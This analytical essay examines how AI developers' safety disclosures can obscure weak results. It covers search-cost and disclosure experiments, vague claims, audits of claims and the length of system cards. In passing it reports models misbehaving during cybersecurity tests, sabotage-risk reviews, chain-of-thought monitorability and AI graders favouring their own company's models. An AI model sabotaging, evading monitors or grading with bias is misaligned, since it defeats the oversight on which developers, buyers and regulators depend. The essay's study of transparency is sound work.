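A customer visits another firm if she expects the savings to outweigh the effort of the visit. A firm can therefore keep her by making the next visit harder, or by making her expect it to be harder.

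If people find searching more burdensome the longer they do it, a firm that prolongs a customer's visit makes her next one more costly. Suppose *t* minutes of searching costs her *t*²/100 dollars in total. If each visit takes 10 minutes, the first costs her $1 and the second $3. If the first firm keeps her for 20 minutes instead, a 10-minute visit elsewhere will cost her $5. A customer who expects to save $4 by looking elsewhere would therefore leave the first firm after a 10-minute visit but buy from it after a 20-minute one.

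This can have a large effect on prices. Suppose two firms make a product at no cost and have 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $100. Twenty are experts who know both prices, and the other 80 must visit to find out. If the firms cannot obfuscate and a second visit costs a customer about $9.50, Ellison and Wolitzky's formulas imply that each firm will pick its price at random from about $33 to $50, since its rival could easily undercut a predictable price. A firm that charged more than $50 would lose its visitors.

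Now suppose the firms can obfuscate by slowing customers' visits. A firm charging $50 sells only to the 40 customers who happened to visit it first, because the experts buy from its cheaper rival. It can charge these 40 a little more if it also makes its visits a little slower. The same is true at every higher price until the top of the range reaches $100. Prices then run from about $67 to $100, and visits are slow enough that a second one would cost a customer at least $19. A firm earns about $4,000 at either end of the range, selling to 40 customers at $100 or to 60, including the experts, at $67. Prices have doubled for everyone, even the experts, who lose no time to the slower visits.

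A firm can also discourage customers from searching further by making them expect it to take longer, even if each minute of searching is no more burdensome than the last. Suppose a homeowner doesn't know how long builders usually take to give a quote. If the first builder takes all afternoon, she may expect the next to take just as long, and so accept the first quote. Economists call this signal jamming, because the builder distorts the evidence she learns from.

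A rational homeowner knows that builders do this and allows for it, but each builder still has a reason to do it. If he gave a quick quote, she would conclude that quotes are quick to get and ask for another. Builders must waste enough time to deter a second visit even when quotes are naturally at their quickest, so they nearly always waste more than they need to. This can leave both sides worse off, because homeowners who expect delays won't look for a builder unless prices are lower.

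Ellison and Wolitzky conclude that if obfuscation costs firms nothing and customers do any searching, some firms must obfuscate in equilibrium. The exception is a market where searching is already so slow that customers would buy at the highest price without any added delay. A monopolist also has no reason to obfuscate in this model, because its customers have no rival firms to visit.

Making search easier may therefore help customers less than expected. If a better website reduced the unavoidable time per visit in the two-firm example, the firms could add the time back, and prices would still run from $67 to $100. *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, states the general result more cautiously, saying that firms at least partly offset a fall in search costs by obfuscating more. The offset is probably incomplete in practice, since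 some Pricewatch shoppers still searched quite effectively.

Experts, the customers who know all the prices, have a similarly mixed effect. When there are more of them, firms charge less. But other customers then have more reason to visit a second firm, because they might find a lower price there, so firms obfuscate more to keep them from looking.

If obfuscation costs money, the firms with the lowest prices don't obfuscate, and the firm with the highest price obfuscates the most. At prices in between, a firm that charges more may obfuscate more or less, so a regulator who finds one firm more obscure than another can't safely conclude that it charges more. Firms that don't obfuscate also benefit when their rivals do, because customers are reluctant to visit firms whose information takes longer to check.

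### When readers overestimate their own understanding

Rational customers can be short of time, but they do not misjudge what they read. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested what happens when readers can make mistakes, using a variant of the number-guessing game from their research on silence. In this version, senders had to give a truthful report and could choose only how complicated to make it.

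The main sessions had 294 participants, mostly undergraduates, who each played 30 rounds in randomly assigned roles. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between -10 and 10, which added up to the secret number. A report of length 1 was the secret number itself, and the receiver had to add up anything longer. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. As before, receivers earned more for closer guesses and senders for higher ones. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report length and the guess.

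The average report contained nearly ten numbers. Senders chose a length of 5 or less in 43% of cases, 15 or more in 38%, and the maximum of 20 in a quarter. If receivers had been suspicious enough of long reports, unravelling would have occurred, and every sender with a number above 1 would have reported it simply.

| Secret number | Reports of length 5 or less | Reports of length 15 or more | Average guess |
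|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 72.8% | 2.18 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 61.6% | 3.40 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 39.0% | 5.17 |
| 8 | 71.0% | 14.1% | 7.72 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 9.4% | 9.60 |

The median guess was right for every secret number, but receivers' mistakes tended to favour senders with something to hide. When a report had 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.46 and the guess averaged 4.11. Some of this gap arose because nearly 10% of receivers ran out of time on these reports and the computer guessed at random for them. Receivers who answered in time still overestimated the number by 0.48 on average.

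Feedback after every round helped receivers less in this experiment than in the researchers' experiment on silence, where receivers eventually learned to be sceptical. Their average error on reports of 15 or more numbers fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Senders also got better at using long reports for low numbers and short ones for high numbers. In the last ten rounds, senders whose number was 5 or less still put more than ten numbers in their reports on average.

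Jin and colleagues considered two main explanations. One was that receivers were naive and did not realise that senders use long reports to hide low numbers. To test this, the researchers asked participants after the last round to estimate the average secret number behind reports of length 16 to 20. Only 12.6% guessed too high. The average estimate was 2.5, while the true figure was 3.6, so participants were, if anything, too suspicious when asked directly. Yet during the game, their average guess for such reports had been 4.2.

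Overconfidence explains the difference better. The researchers gave 160 of the participants a paid arithmetic test with four sums of 20 numbers each, and 33.8% believed they had answered more questions correctly than they had. A receiver who hurriedly adds up a long report and gets 7 has probably made a mistake, because senders rarely present a 7 in a long report, so she should guess lower. If she is overconfident about her arithmetic, she will guess 7 even though she knows that long reports usually hide low numbers.

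The researchers compared the explanations by simulating receivers who made arithmetic errors as often as the real ones. With accurate beliefs about senders and about their own errors, the simulated receivers underestimated numbers in the middle of the range by 0.18 on average, whereas real receivers overestimated them by 0.10. Making 12.6% of the simulated receivers naive reduced the underestimate only to 0.15, but adding overconfidence turned it into an overestimate of 0.02. This suggests that overconfidence matters more than naivety, though the estimates of both rely on participants' reports of their own beliefs, and the researchers did not pay them for accurate answers.

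Doing sums under time pressure is quite different from reading a system card, which a buyer can study for days. But a system card is much harder to understand than a sum, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people's overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the task. If overconfidence is the main problem, warning readers that companies hide bad news in complicated documents won't be enough. Readers would also need to learn how often they misunderstand what they read.

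### When a good product is complicated

In the experiment, reports were complicated only because senders made them so. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) analyses the more realistic case in which some products are also complicated by nature. A designer decides whether to make a good or a bad product and whether to make it easier or harder to understand. The buyer can see how complicated the product is, but not whether the designer made it that way. She then studies it and may misjudge whether it is good, especially if it is complicated.

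Suppose the buyer misjudges one product in five when she studies them, but trusts the designer enough to buy without studying the product. If the product is good and simple enough to study, she will wrongly reject it 20% of the time. If it is so complicated that studying it would tell her little, she will rely on her trust and buy it. The designer of a good product therefore has a reason to make it complicated.

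Now suppose the buyer distrusts the designer and will buy only if her own study of the product is favourable. She will never buy a bad product that is too complicated to study, but there is a 20% chance she will buy a simple bad one, because she may misjudge it. The designer of a bad product therefore has a reason to make it simple. Complexity is a sign of poor quality only when the buyer's trust is moderate, because designers then simplify good products and complicate bad ones.

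These results depend on buyers making mistakes. If designers could make a product so clear that nobody would misjudge it, they would make only good products and always keep them simple.

Asriyan and colleagues also differ from Ellison and Wolitzky about competition. They find that products become better and simpler when buyers can turn more easily to another designer. The results differ because complexity plays a different role in each model. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, it discourages customers from visiting rivals, so it is useful only to firms that have rivals. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, it affects only what the buyer learns about the product she is considering, and a designer who might lose her to a rival has more reason to offer something good and simple.

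### What carries over to AI safety

These economists all assume that firms choose complexity for their own benefit. Their models can show when an AI developer would have a motive to obfuscate, but they can't show that any developer has acted on it.

The search model applies only if easier comparison would send some customers to a rival. If few buyers choose an AI model for its safety, a developer gains little by making its safety claims hard to compare. It may gain more by being obscure to regulators and journalists, who aren't choosing between products but could cause trouble for it if they found a serious problem. *Complex Disclosure* fits this situation better because it involves a single sender who wants a reader to think well of one result.

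Both of Ellison and Wolitzky's mechanisms could affect buyers who do compare safety. A procurement officer with a week to assess four vendors might spend three days on the first system card. She would then have less time for the other three, and might expect them to be just as slow to read. But she can check the length of all four cards before she starts, so an unusually long one could put her off. It is harder to foresee that a card leaves its main terms undefined or that its test methods are in another document, which she may discover only after hours of reading.

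A reader can also stop reading and treat the claim as unproven. Customers in the search model always complete a visit once they begin, so obfuscation is safer for the firm than it would be with a reader who gives up. A large customer could even refuse to buy until the developer answers its questions.

Safety is also harder to compare than price, even when developers write clearly. A shopper can see at once which of two prices is lower, but a buyer comparing two AI models has to consider several kinds of risk, and each developer may rate them on its own scale. These differing scales resemble the mattress shops' different names for the same product, but they have a plausible innocent cause. Developers wrote their frameworks separately, when nobody had an established way to measure these risks. Agreeing on a common scale would take effort, and a developer that adopted one would gain little until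 others did the same.

Pricewatch shoppers found out about the $40 shipping fee at checkout, so they could learn to look for it, but buyers rarely find out whether a claim about catastrophic risk was accurate. Receivers in *Complex Disclosure* learned the truth after every round and still overestimated the numbers behind complicated reports, which suggests that readers of system cards will find it even harder to correct their mistakes.

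Expert readers could make up for some of this, since one careful analysis of a system card can save thousands of other people the trouble of reading it. But the experts in the search model get their information without effort, whereas a researcher can't find out how many people took part in a test if the developer hasn't published the number. Pricewatch had more power than most AI evaluators do. It could tell retailers how much to charge for delivery, and it later required them to supply their shipping charges and ranked them by total price. Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to do their work, so they have little power to impose a format, while governments and large customers have more.

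### Predictions for published documents

If developers use complexity to hide bad results, unfavourable results should be harder to check than favourable ones in the same document. Developers might also withhold details of bad results for security reasons, so a fair test would compare only details that are safe to publish, such as the number of participants. If developers report these details equally well for good and bad results, they probably aren't using complexity to hide the bad ones.

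Obstacles that readers can see in advance are probably less common than hidden ones, because they may drive readers away. An obfuscated disclosure would likely have a polished summary and a clear list of contents, with the difficulties in the definitions and methods. A rough summary followed by well-organised methods would suggest haste or poor editing rather than deliberate obfuscation.

Language models can already summarise a 200-page document in minutes, and better tools should reduce the time it takes to trace a claim to its evidence. If Ellison and Wolitzky's offset result applies here, developers will undo part of this gain by publishing longer or more scattered documents. Researchers could test this by timing competent readers as they check the same kind of claim in older and newer documents, using the tools available when each was published. If checking times fall by as much as the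 tools would allow, developers are not offsetting the gain. Document length alone would be poor evidence, because developers may also be running more tests.

The theories make different predictions about how competition affects obfuscation, so comparing one developer's documents before and after a rival catches up would help decide between them. The search model implies that a developer has little reason to obfuscate until a close rival appears. Asriyan and colleagues would expect the rival's arrival to make the documents clearer. Their theory also implies that a developer will write more simply after losing the public's trust, even if its models are no safer. A simple system card from a developer that few people trust is therefore not reassuring in itself.

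Developers' attitudes to a common reporting format could also help show which theory is right. If unravelling works, the developer with the safest model should want a format that makes comparison easy. In the search model, even the clearest firms profit from their rivals' obscurity, so none of them has much reason to press for such a format. A public endorsement would be weak evidence because it is so easy to make. It would be stronger evidence if a developer adopted a format that its rivals also used, and kept using it after a bad result.

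## Vague claims

A developer's claim can be hard to check even when it is short and easy to read. An example is "The model provides no meaningful uplift to novices," where "uplift" means what people can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. Readers cannot tell from this claim what the developer measured, or what result would have led to a different conclusion.

### Three kinds of vagueness

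Some claims are vague because they use undefined terms. "Meaningful uplift", for example, might mean that novices answered more exam questions correctly, worked faster in a laboratory, or finished a procedure they would otherwise have failed. Developers can also use the same word for different measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what developers publish about whether an overseer can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic reports scores for several of the same qualities as its rivals, such as legibility, but defines and measures them differently, so readers can't compare the scores directly.

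Words for small probabilities cause similar trouble. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". One reader might take this to mean one chance in a thousand and another one in a million, so outsiders can't tell whether METR and Anthropic had similar probabilities in mind. METR's agreement is still informative, because METR also identified several supporting claims it considered weak.

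For other claims, the developer doesn't give a threshold or doesn't state what it compared the result with. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though their models' scores on biological and cyber tests often look high. Without that explanation, a reader could accept every score and still be unable to tell whether they support the developer's conclusion.

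OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4o could change people's opinions shows that developers can disclose both what they compared a model with and what thresholds they used. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI compared the model's persuasiveness with that of human articles, audio clips and conversations, and registered its thresholds in advance. The model's voice output was rated low risk, while its text "marginally" crossed into medium. Readers can dispute these thresholds because they know how OpenAI reached the rating. Someone who saw only the label "medium" would not know that the text had barely crossed the threshold.

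The third kind of vagueness is a missing method. *EvalCards* (2025) observes that developers often report a benchmark score without saying what ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked at claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible sources had published question-by-question results for the tasks its claim was about. Two models can get the same average score by answering different questions correctly, so readers need those results to know whether the models behave alike. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that non-technical details, such as who ran a test, also shape the results, and points out that academic researchers have long had to declare conflicts of interest.

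If the method is public, outsiders can check a claim without the developer's help. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs. Epoch's scores have a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so it should be able to detect a developer's score that differs by more than roughly 4 to 6 points.

Readers can sometimes compensate for information missing from a disclosure. If a developer publishes a score but no threshold, readers can apply their own. If it names a public benchmark but omits the settings, a researcher can choose sensible ones and rerun the test, although any difference in results might come from the settings. An undefined term is the hardest omission to compensate for, because the developer can always reply that a contrary result measured something else.

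### Making one claim checkable

The table below starts with an invented claim and adds one element in each row.

| Element added | Wording | What an outsider can now do |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The model provides no meaningful uplift to novices in biology." | Ask what it means |
| Definition | "Uplift is the increase in the share of untrained people who complete our laboratory exercise." | Look for other studies that measured the same thing |
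| Comparator | "We compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet." | Judge whether this is the right baseline |
| Threshold | "We would have called the uplift meaningful if the model had at least doubled the completion rate." | Name a result that would refute the claim, or argue that the threshold is too high |
| Result | "With the model, 30 of 150 people finished. Without it, 27 of 150 did." | Calculate whether the study was large enough to rule out a doubling |
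| Method | "Participants had 40 hours and used the release version with its safeguards off. Graders did not know who had used the model." | Judge how realistic the test was and, with a laboratory and the same access, repeat it |

The study was large enough to rule out a doubling in the likelihood of finishing. People with the model were 1.11 times as likely to finish, and the 95% confidence interval, a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.7 to 1.8. The full claim is still only about a hundred words long, and critics can challenge several specific parts of it.

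Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The rewritten claim makes the first two clear, but the connection remains uncertain because an exercise that is safe to give to 300 volunteers may reveal little about their ability to make a weapon.

### Two audits of published claims

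Two audits from 2026 suggest that few published claims are this specific. Chaudhury scored 61 claims on six aspects of reproducibility, judged 13 of them (21%) directly verifiable, and presented the audit as a proof of concept. If the 61 were a random sample of developers' claims, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 33%, so the audit is better evidence that verifiable claims are a minority than it is for any exact figure. The standard was also strict, since a determined researcher might still be able to check a claim that failed it by finding evidence the developer had not released with the claim or by running a new test.

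Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worse than the rest, but the sample was not limited to the leading AI companies. It came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, an academic project that runs the same benchmarks on many developers' models. Chaudhury's sample represents the leading companies more closely but is much smaller. The two audits' percentages are also not comparable, because one audit measures whether outsiders can verify a claim and the other measures how well the evidence supports it. Both depend on judgements such as whether a phrase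 is ambiguous.

Neither audit compared favourable results with unfavourable ones, which would test more directly whether weak safety claims are a sign that developers are hiding bad results. The claims may also be weak because safety is harder to measure than, say, accuracy in mathematics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in depth. Many people who publish models there have no large business to protect, so habit and a lack of established methods probably explain much of the pattern.

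### How readers respond to vague statements

A fully sceptical buyer would take "at least six" apples in Grossman's example to mean exactly six. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested whether people are that sceptical, using a number-guessing game like those of Jin and colleagues, with secret numbers from 0 to 5. In one version, senders could report any range that contained the number, so a sender with a 2 could say "between 2 and 5". In the other, they had to report the exact number or say nothing. Participants played 15 rounds and learned their payoffs after each.

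The researchers based their predictions on a model with two kinds of reader. A sophisticated reader assumes the true number is the lowest in the range, while a naive reader guesses the middle. If a sender with a 2 says "between 2 and 5", the sophisticated reader guesses 2 and the naive one guesses 3.5. The sender therefore loses nothing by being vague and gains whenever the reader is naive. If half of all readers are naive, the model predicts the following.

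| True number | Report when ranges are allowed | Naive reader's guess | Report when only exact numbers are allowed | Naive reader's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2.5 | Nothing | 2.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | Nothing | 2.5 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | "2" | 2 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | "3" | 3 |
| 4 | "4 to 5" | 4.5 | "4" | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | "5" | 5 |

In this example, naive readers guess 1.25 too high on average when senders can use ranges, and 0.67 too high when they can't. Sophisticated readers do slightly better with ranges, because they can work out the exact number from any range, whereas without ranges they can't tell whether a silent sender has a 0 or a 1.

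Most senders in the experiment behaved much as the model predicts. Their most common vague message was close to the ideal one, and they disclosed more often when they could be vague. Some receivers were naive and others were sophisticated, and the naive ones made smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact. Receivers became more sophisticated with practice, and senders adjusted.

The overall benefit of exact reporting is less certain. Receivers guessed more accurately on average under exact reporting, but the difference was not statistically significant across all senders. Deversi and colleagues attribute this to a few senders who drew a 5 and failed to report it. The difference was significant among senders who acted in their own interest, who are probably a better guide to how companies behave. But this result deserves some caution because it appears only when researchers leave out some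 participants.

Vague safety claims may be harder to discount than the ranges in this game. A receiver who saw "2 to 5" knew that 2 was the worst possibility, but a reader who sees "limited capability" first has to guess the worst result that someone could honestly call limited.

### One trial, several true summaries

A precise result can also become vague when someone summarises it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading AI models without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Assessors judged each task without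 knowing which group a participant was in.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so it is accurate to say that AI provided no significant uplift.

Too few people finished for the trial to estimate the size of any effect precisely. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as those in the other group (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Even if ten people with AI had finished, about double the rate in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

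In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Results for a single task were just as sensitive to the choice of analysis. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

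Someone summarising the trial could therefore write "no significant uplift" or "a doubling is not excluded", and both would be true. Hong and colleagues reported both the main result and the wider range of possibilities in their abstract, but a system card could mislead readers by repeating only one. If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling, this trial could not show that a model was below it. A fair one-sentence summary would be that the researchers found no clear effect, but too few people finished to rule out a large one.

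The meaning of "uplift" also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. A developer could cite this study as evidence of large uplift or Hong's trial as evidence of little, so it needs to specify whether it means solving problems or doing laboratory work. It also needs to give the date of the models, because Hong and colleagues tested those of mid-2025, and their result is weak evidence about more capable models released since.

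### Precise numbers that support little

A developer can define its terms, set a threshold and describe its method, yet still measure something that is a poor indicator of safety. Kumari describes a paper on this problem that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026. One thing the paper criticizes is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refused every question about suicide might score well, even though someone in distress may need a kind response and directions to human help.

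Anthropic also criticises tests that use only one prompt, because a model may refuse at first and comply after several follow-up questions. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner with money. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations, with another AI model playing the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

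A published safety rate can change greatly depending on whether the developer counts responses or conversations. Suppose 99% of a model's responses are acceptable and each response is equally likely to fail, whatever came before. About 18% of conversations with 20 responses will then contain at least one failure. The developer could report that the model was safe 99% of the time if it counted responses, or about 82% of the time if it counted conversations.

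Safety results also depend on who or what grades the responses. Developers often use an AI model, and Anthropic warns that such a grader may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, or favour models from the same company. The template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* is therefore designed for developers to state whether a person or a model did the grading, and which model. They are also meant to give the date and the number of test items. But the separate section for quantitative safety evidence is optional, so a developer could leave out benchmark scores and still have a valid card.

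Anthropic advises developers to start with a clearly defined question and to distinguish observing a model's behaviour from testing what caused it. For instance, "the model resisted 95% of attacks after we added a filter" does not show that the filter helped. To show that, the developer would have to run the same attacks with the filter off.

### Hazards, immature measures and reporting standards

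Developers have two good reasons to be vague about dangerous capabilities. The first is that publishing test materials could be hazardous. Developers may also be justified in withholding detailed scores, since a breakdown by task might show an attacker where the model is most useful. But Hong and colleagues safely published their definitions, comparator, number of participants and criteria for success. Their tasks were stand-ins for dangerous work, so a developer that tests the dangerous work itself would have to withhold more.

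The second reason is that measurement is still immature. Anthropic cannot yet specify which tests will be decisive, so its policy relies, as Samadi notes, on making a strong argument for safety in each case. OpenAI sets named thresholds but also uses "holistic judgement" to decide whether a model has crossed one. These are reasonable responses to poor measures. If a developer promised to act when a model scored 50% on a benchmark, it might later learn that the benchmark revealed little about real danger. The gap between the two studies of novices shows how easily this could happen. But a developer can still publish the provisional threshold it used for a release and explain any later change.

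Reporting standards are meant to separate what outsiders need to know about a test from the hazardous material in it. Brundage and colleagues cite STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany a model. For a test of uplift, such a standard could require developers to disclose everything in the rewritten claim while letting them keep the laboratory protocol private. Samadi's similar list of what readers should be able to see includes what the developer tested, the comparator, the threshold, which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to defeat them, and what remains uncertain.

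A common standard also makes it easier to judge whether a vague claim is obfuscation, because a developer can no longer plausibly say it didn't know what outsiders needed.

Standards can't make every claim verifiable, however clearly a developer writes it. For example, California law requires training-data summaries, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* finds that outsiders still face significant technical barriers to checking them through access to the AI model. A voluntary standard also can't stop a developer from leaving out a test. In *Spin Doctors*, senders were more likely to stay silent when they could not be vague, and developers with poor results might do the same. Even so, the paper's model predicts that readers' beliefs will be more accurate on average when senders must be exact, whatever the share of naive readers.

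## Long and scattered documents

Even when a developer defines its terms and publishes its methods, a weak claim can escape scrutiny because no reviewer gets to it. Accurate material can add to this problem. If a disclosure includes a hundred pages of correct benchmark scores, a reviewer who doesn't know which claims matter will spend some of her time on them and have less for the claim that is wrong.

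### What a reviewer can check in 40 hours

Suppose a system card makes 60 claims, 3 of which are false, and a reviewer has 40 hours to check them. If each claim takes 2 hours, she can check 20. If she picks those 20 at random, the chance that all 3 false claims are among the 40 she skips is 40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58, or about 29%, so she has about a 71% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls if claims take longer to check or if the card includes more true claims.

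| Claims in the card | False claims | Hours per claim | Claims checked | Chance of finding a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 71% |
| 60 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 43% |
| 120 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 42% |
| 120 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 67% |

Doubling the time it takes to check each claim lowers the reviewer's chance of finding a false one almost as much as adding 60 true claims. A developer could slow the checking by leaving out its methods, or add true claims by reporting tests that have little bearing on safety. Adding true claims hides a false one better than adding claims that are false as often as the original ones, which lowers the reviewer's chance only slightly, to 67%.

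These figures assume that the reviewer picks claims at random, that every claim takes the same time to check, and that she always recognises a false one. In practice, an expert would start with the claims that support the decision to release the model, which improves her odds. But false claims may take longer to check than true ones, especially if the developer has been vague about them.

A good index can more than make up for the extra length. Suppose the developer marks 30 of the 120 claims as the ones its safety conclusion depends on, and all 3 false claims are among them. A reviewer who checks 20 of those 30 has a 97% chance of finding a false one, which is higher than with the shorter card and no index. A summary that points to the evidence for each claim would also save her time spent looking for it.

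She now relies on the developer's choice of which claims to mark, so she will find none of the false claims if the index omits them all. She could guard against this by spending 10 of her 40 hours on five unmarked claims chosen at random. Her chance of success would fall to 89% if the index is good, but rise from zero to 16% if it omits all three false claims.

### How long the documents are

Anthropic's system cards more than doubled in length between May 2025 and June 2026, and then became shorter.

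| Model | Date of card | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 194 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The last three figures are the final page numbers in Anthropic's June card, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its September card. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* gives the figure for Claude 4. The others come from posts by bloggers who read the cards on release: dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026).

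The July card is shorter partly because Anthropic sometimes omits its most laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier, and it did not consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5. This can't explain the September card, which covers Anthropic's most capable model at the time and is still a third shorter than the one from June. The cards have not grown steadily longer.

Google DeepMind has moved towards longer reports. In October 2026 it published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon with a 217-page safety report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a set of web pages, so comparing word counts is fairer than comparing page counts. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's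 were the longest on average, and Astra's was the longest of OpenAI's. At 240 words a minute, the average system card takes just over two hours to read and the whole collection takes 33 hours. Reading them all would leave the reviewer in the example seven hours for checking.

Documents this long are unusual for AI models in general. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about 1.2 million model cards on Hugging Face and found a median length of 238 words. A third of the models on the site had no card.

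Total length also overstates how much a reader interested in one risk has to read. The contents lists of the two most recent Anthropic cards in the table show how the company divided the pages.

| Subject | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 11 | 13 |
| Catastrophic-risk tests under the safety framework | 23 | 31 |
| Cyberattacks | 16 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 17 | 18 |
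| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 10 | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 41 | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 29 | 27 |
| General capabilities | 43 | 40 |
| Appendices | 4 | 7 |

Someone concerned only with weapons and cyberattacks could skip most of either card. The chapters on welfare and general capabilities, with the appendices, take up 39% of the Opus 5 card, but they are clearly labelled and unlikely to contain a hidden claim about weapons. The appendices list web addresses that Anthropic blocked during a benchmark so that the model couldn't look up the answers. A purchasing officer can skip this list, but researchers need it to repeat the test.

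Both cards begin with a summary of three or four pages that includes bad news. The September summary, for example, reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". But neither summary gives page numbers for its conclusions. The contents list that follows is five pages long and organised by test, so it mainly helps readers who already know which test supports a claim. Adding a section number after each conclusion would be an easy improvement.

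### One model, several documents

The evidence for a single claim may also be spread across several documents. Anthropic's tests of each model feed into "two different documents, published on two different schedules". The system card explains how the new model changes the assessment in the most recent risk report.

This arrangement saves Anthropic from repeating the account of its safeguards in every card, but it can leave an older card out of date. The July card for Opus 5 rates the risk from misalignment as "very low". Anthropic published a risk report in August, after its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and by September it was rating this risk as "low". The card for Opus 5.5, released later that month, gives the same rating and refers readers to the August report. A buyer who read only the July card would therefore have an assessment that Anthropic had probably abandoned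 within weeks.

A reader who followed the links in the September card's summary would find five more documents: the safety framework, a separate compliance framework, the August risk report, a framework for rating attacks on the model's safeguards, and the usage policy. The documents don't always appear together. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 was public by 6 February 2026, but the report on that model's potential for sabotage came out on 10 February. Anthropic then added links to the report in the card.

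Information about GPT-6 Astra is spread across at least four OpenAI documents: the launch post, a safety overview, the system card, and the safety framework that explains the risk ratings. The launch post opens by calling Astra the world's most "aligned" model, while the system card reports that it is harder than its predecessor to monitor through its written reasoning. Both statements could be true. The overview and the card share some passages almost word for word, so readers have to compare them to find out whether the longer one adds anything.

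Scattering makes individual claims harder to judge. Samadi (2026) found this in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* when he scored a passage from OpenAI's safety framework. He gave it 2 out of 4 for explaining how harm might occur, because OpenAI had put that explanation elsewhere in the framework. An auditor who scores only the passage will underrate the documentation, but searching all the related documents takes more time for each claim. *AI Transparency Atlas* also points out that people responding to an incident have to piece together information from several places when they are short of time.

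### Why a developer keeps two safety frameworks

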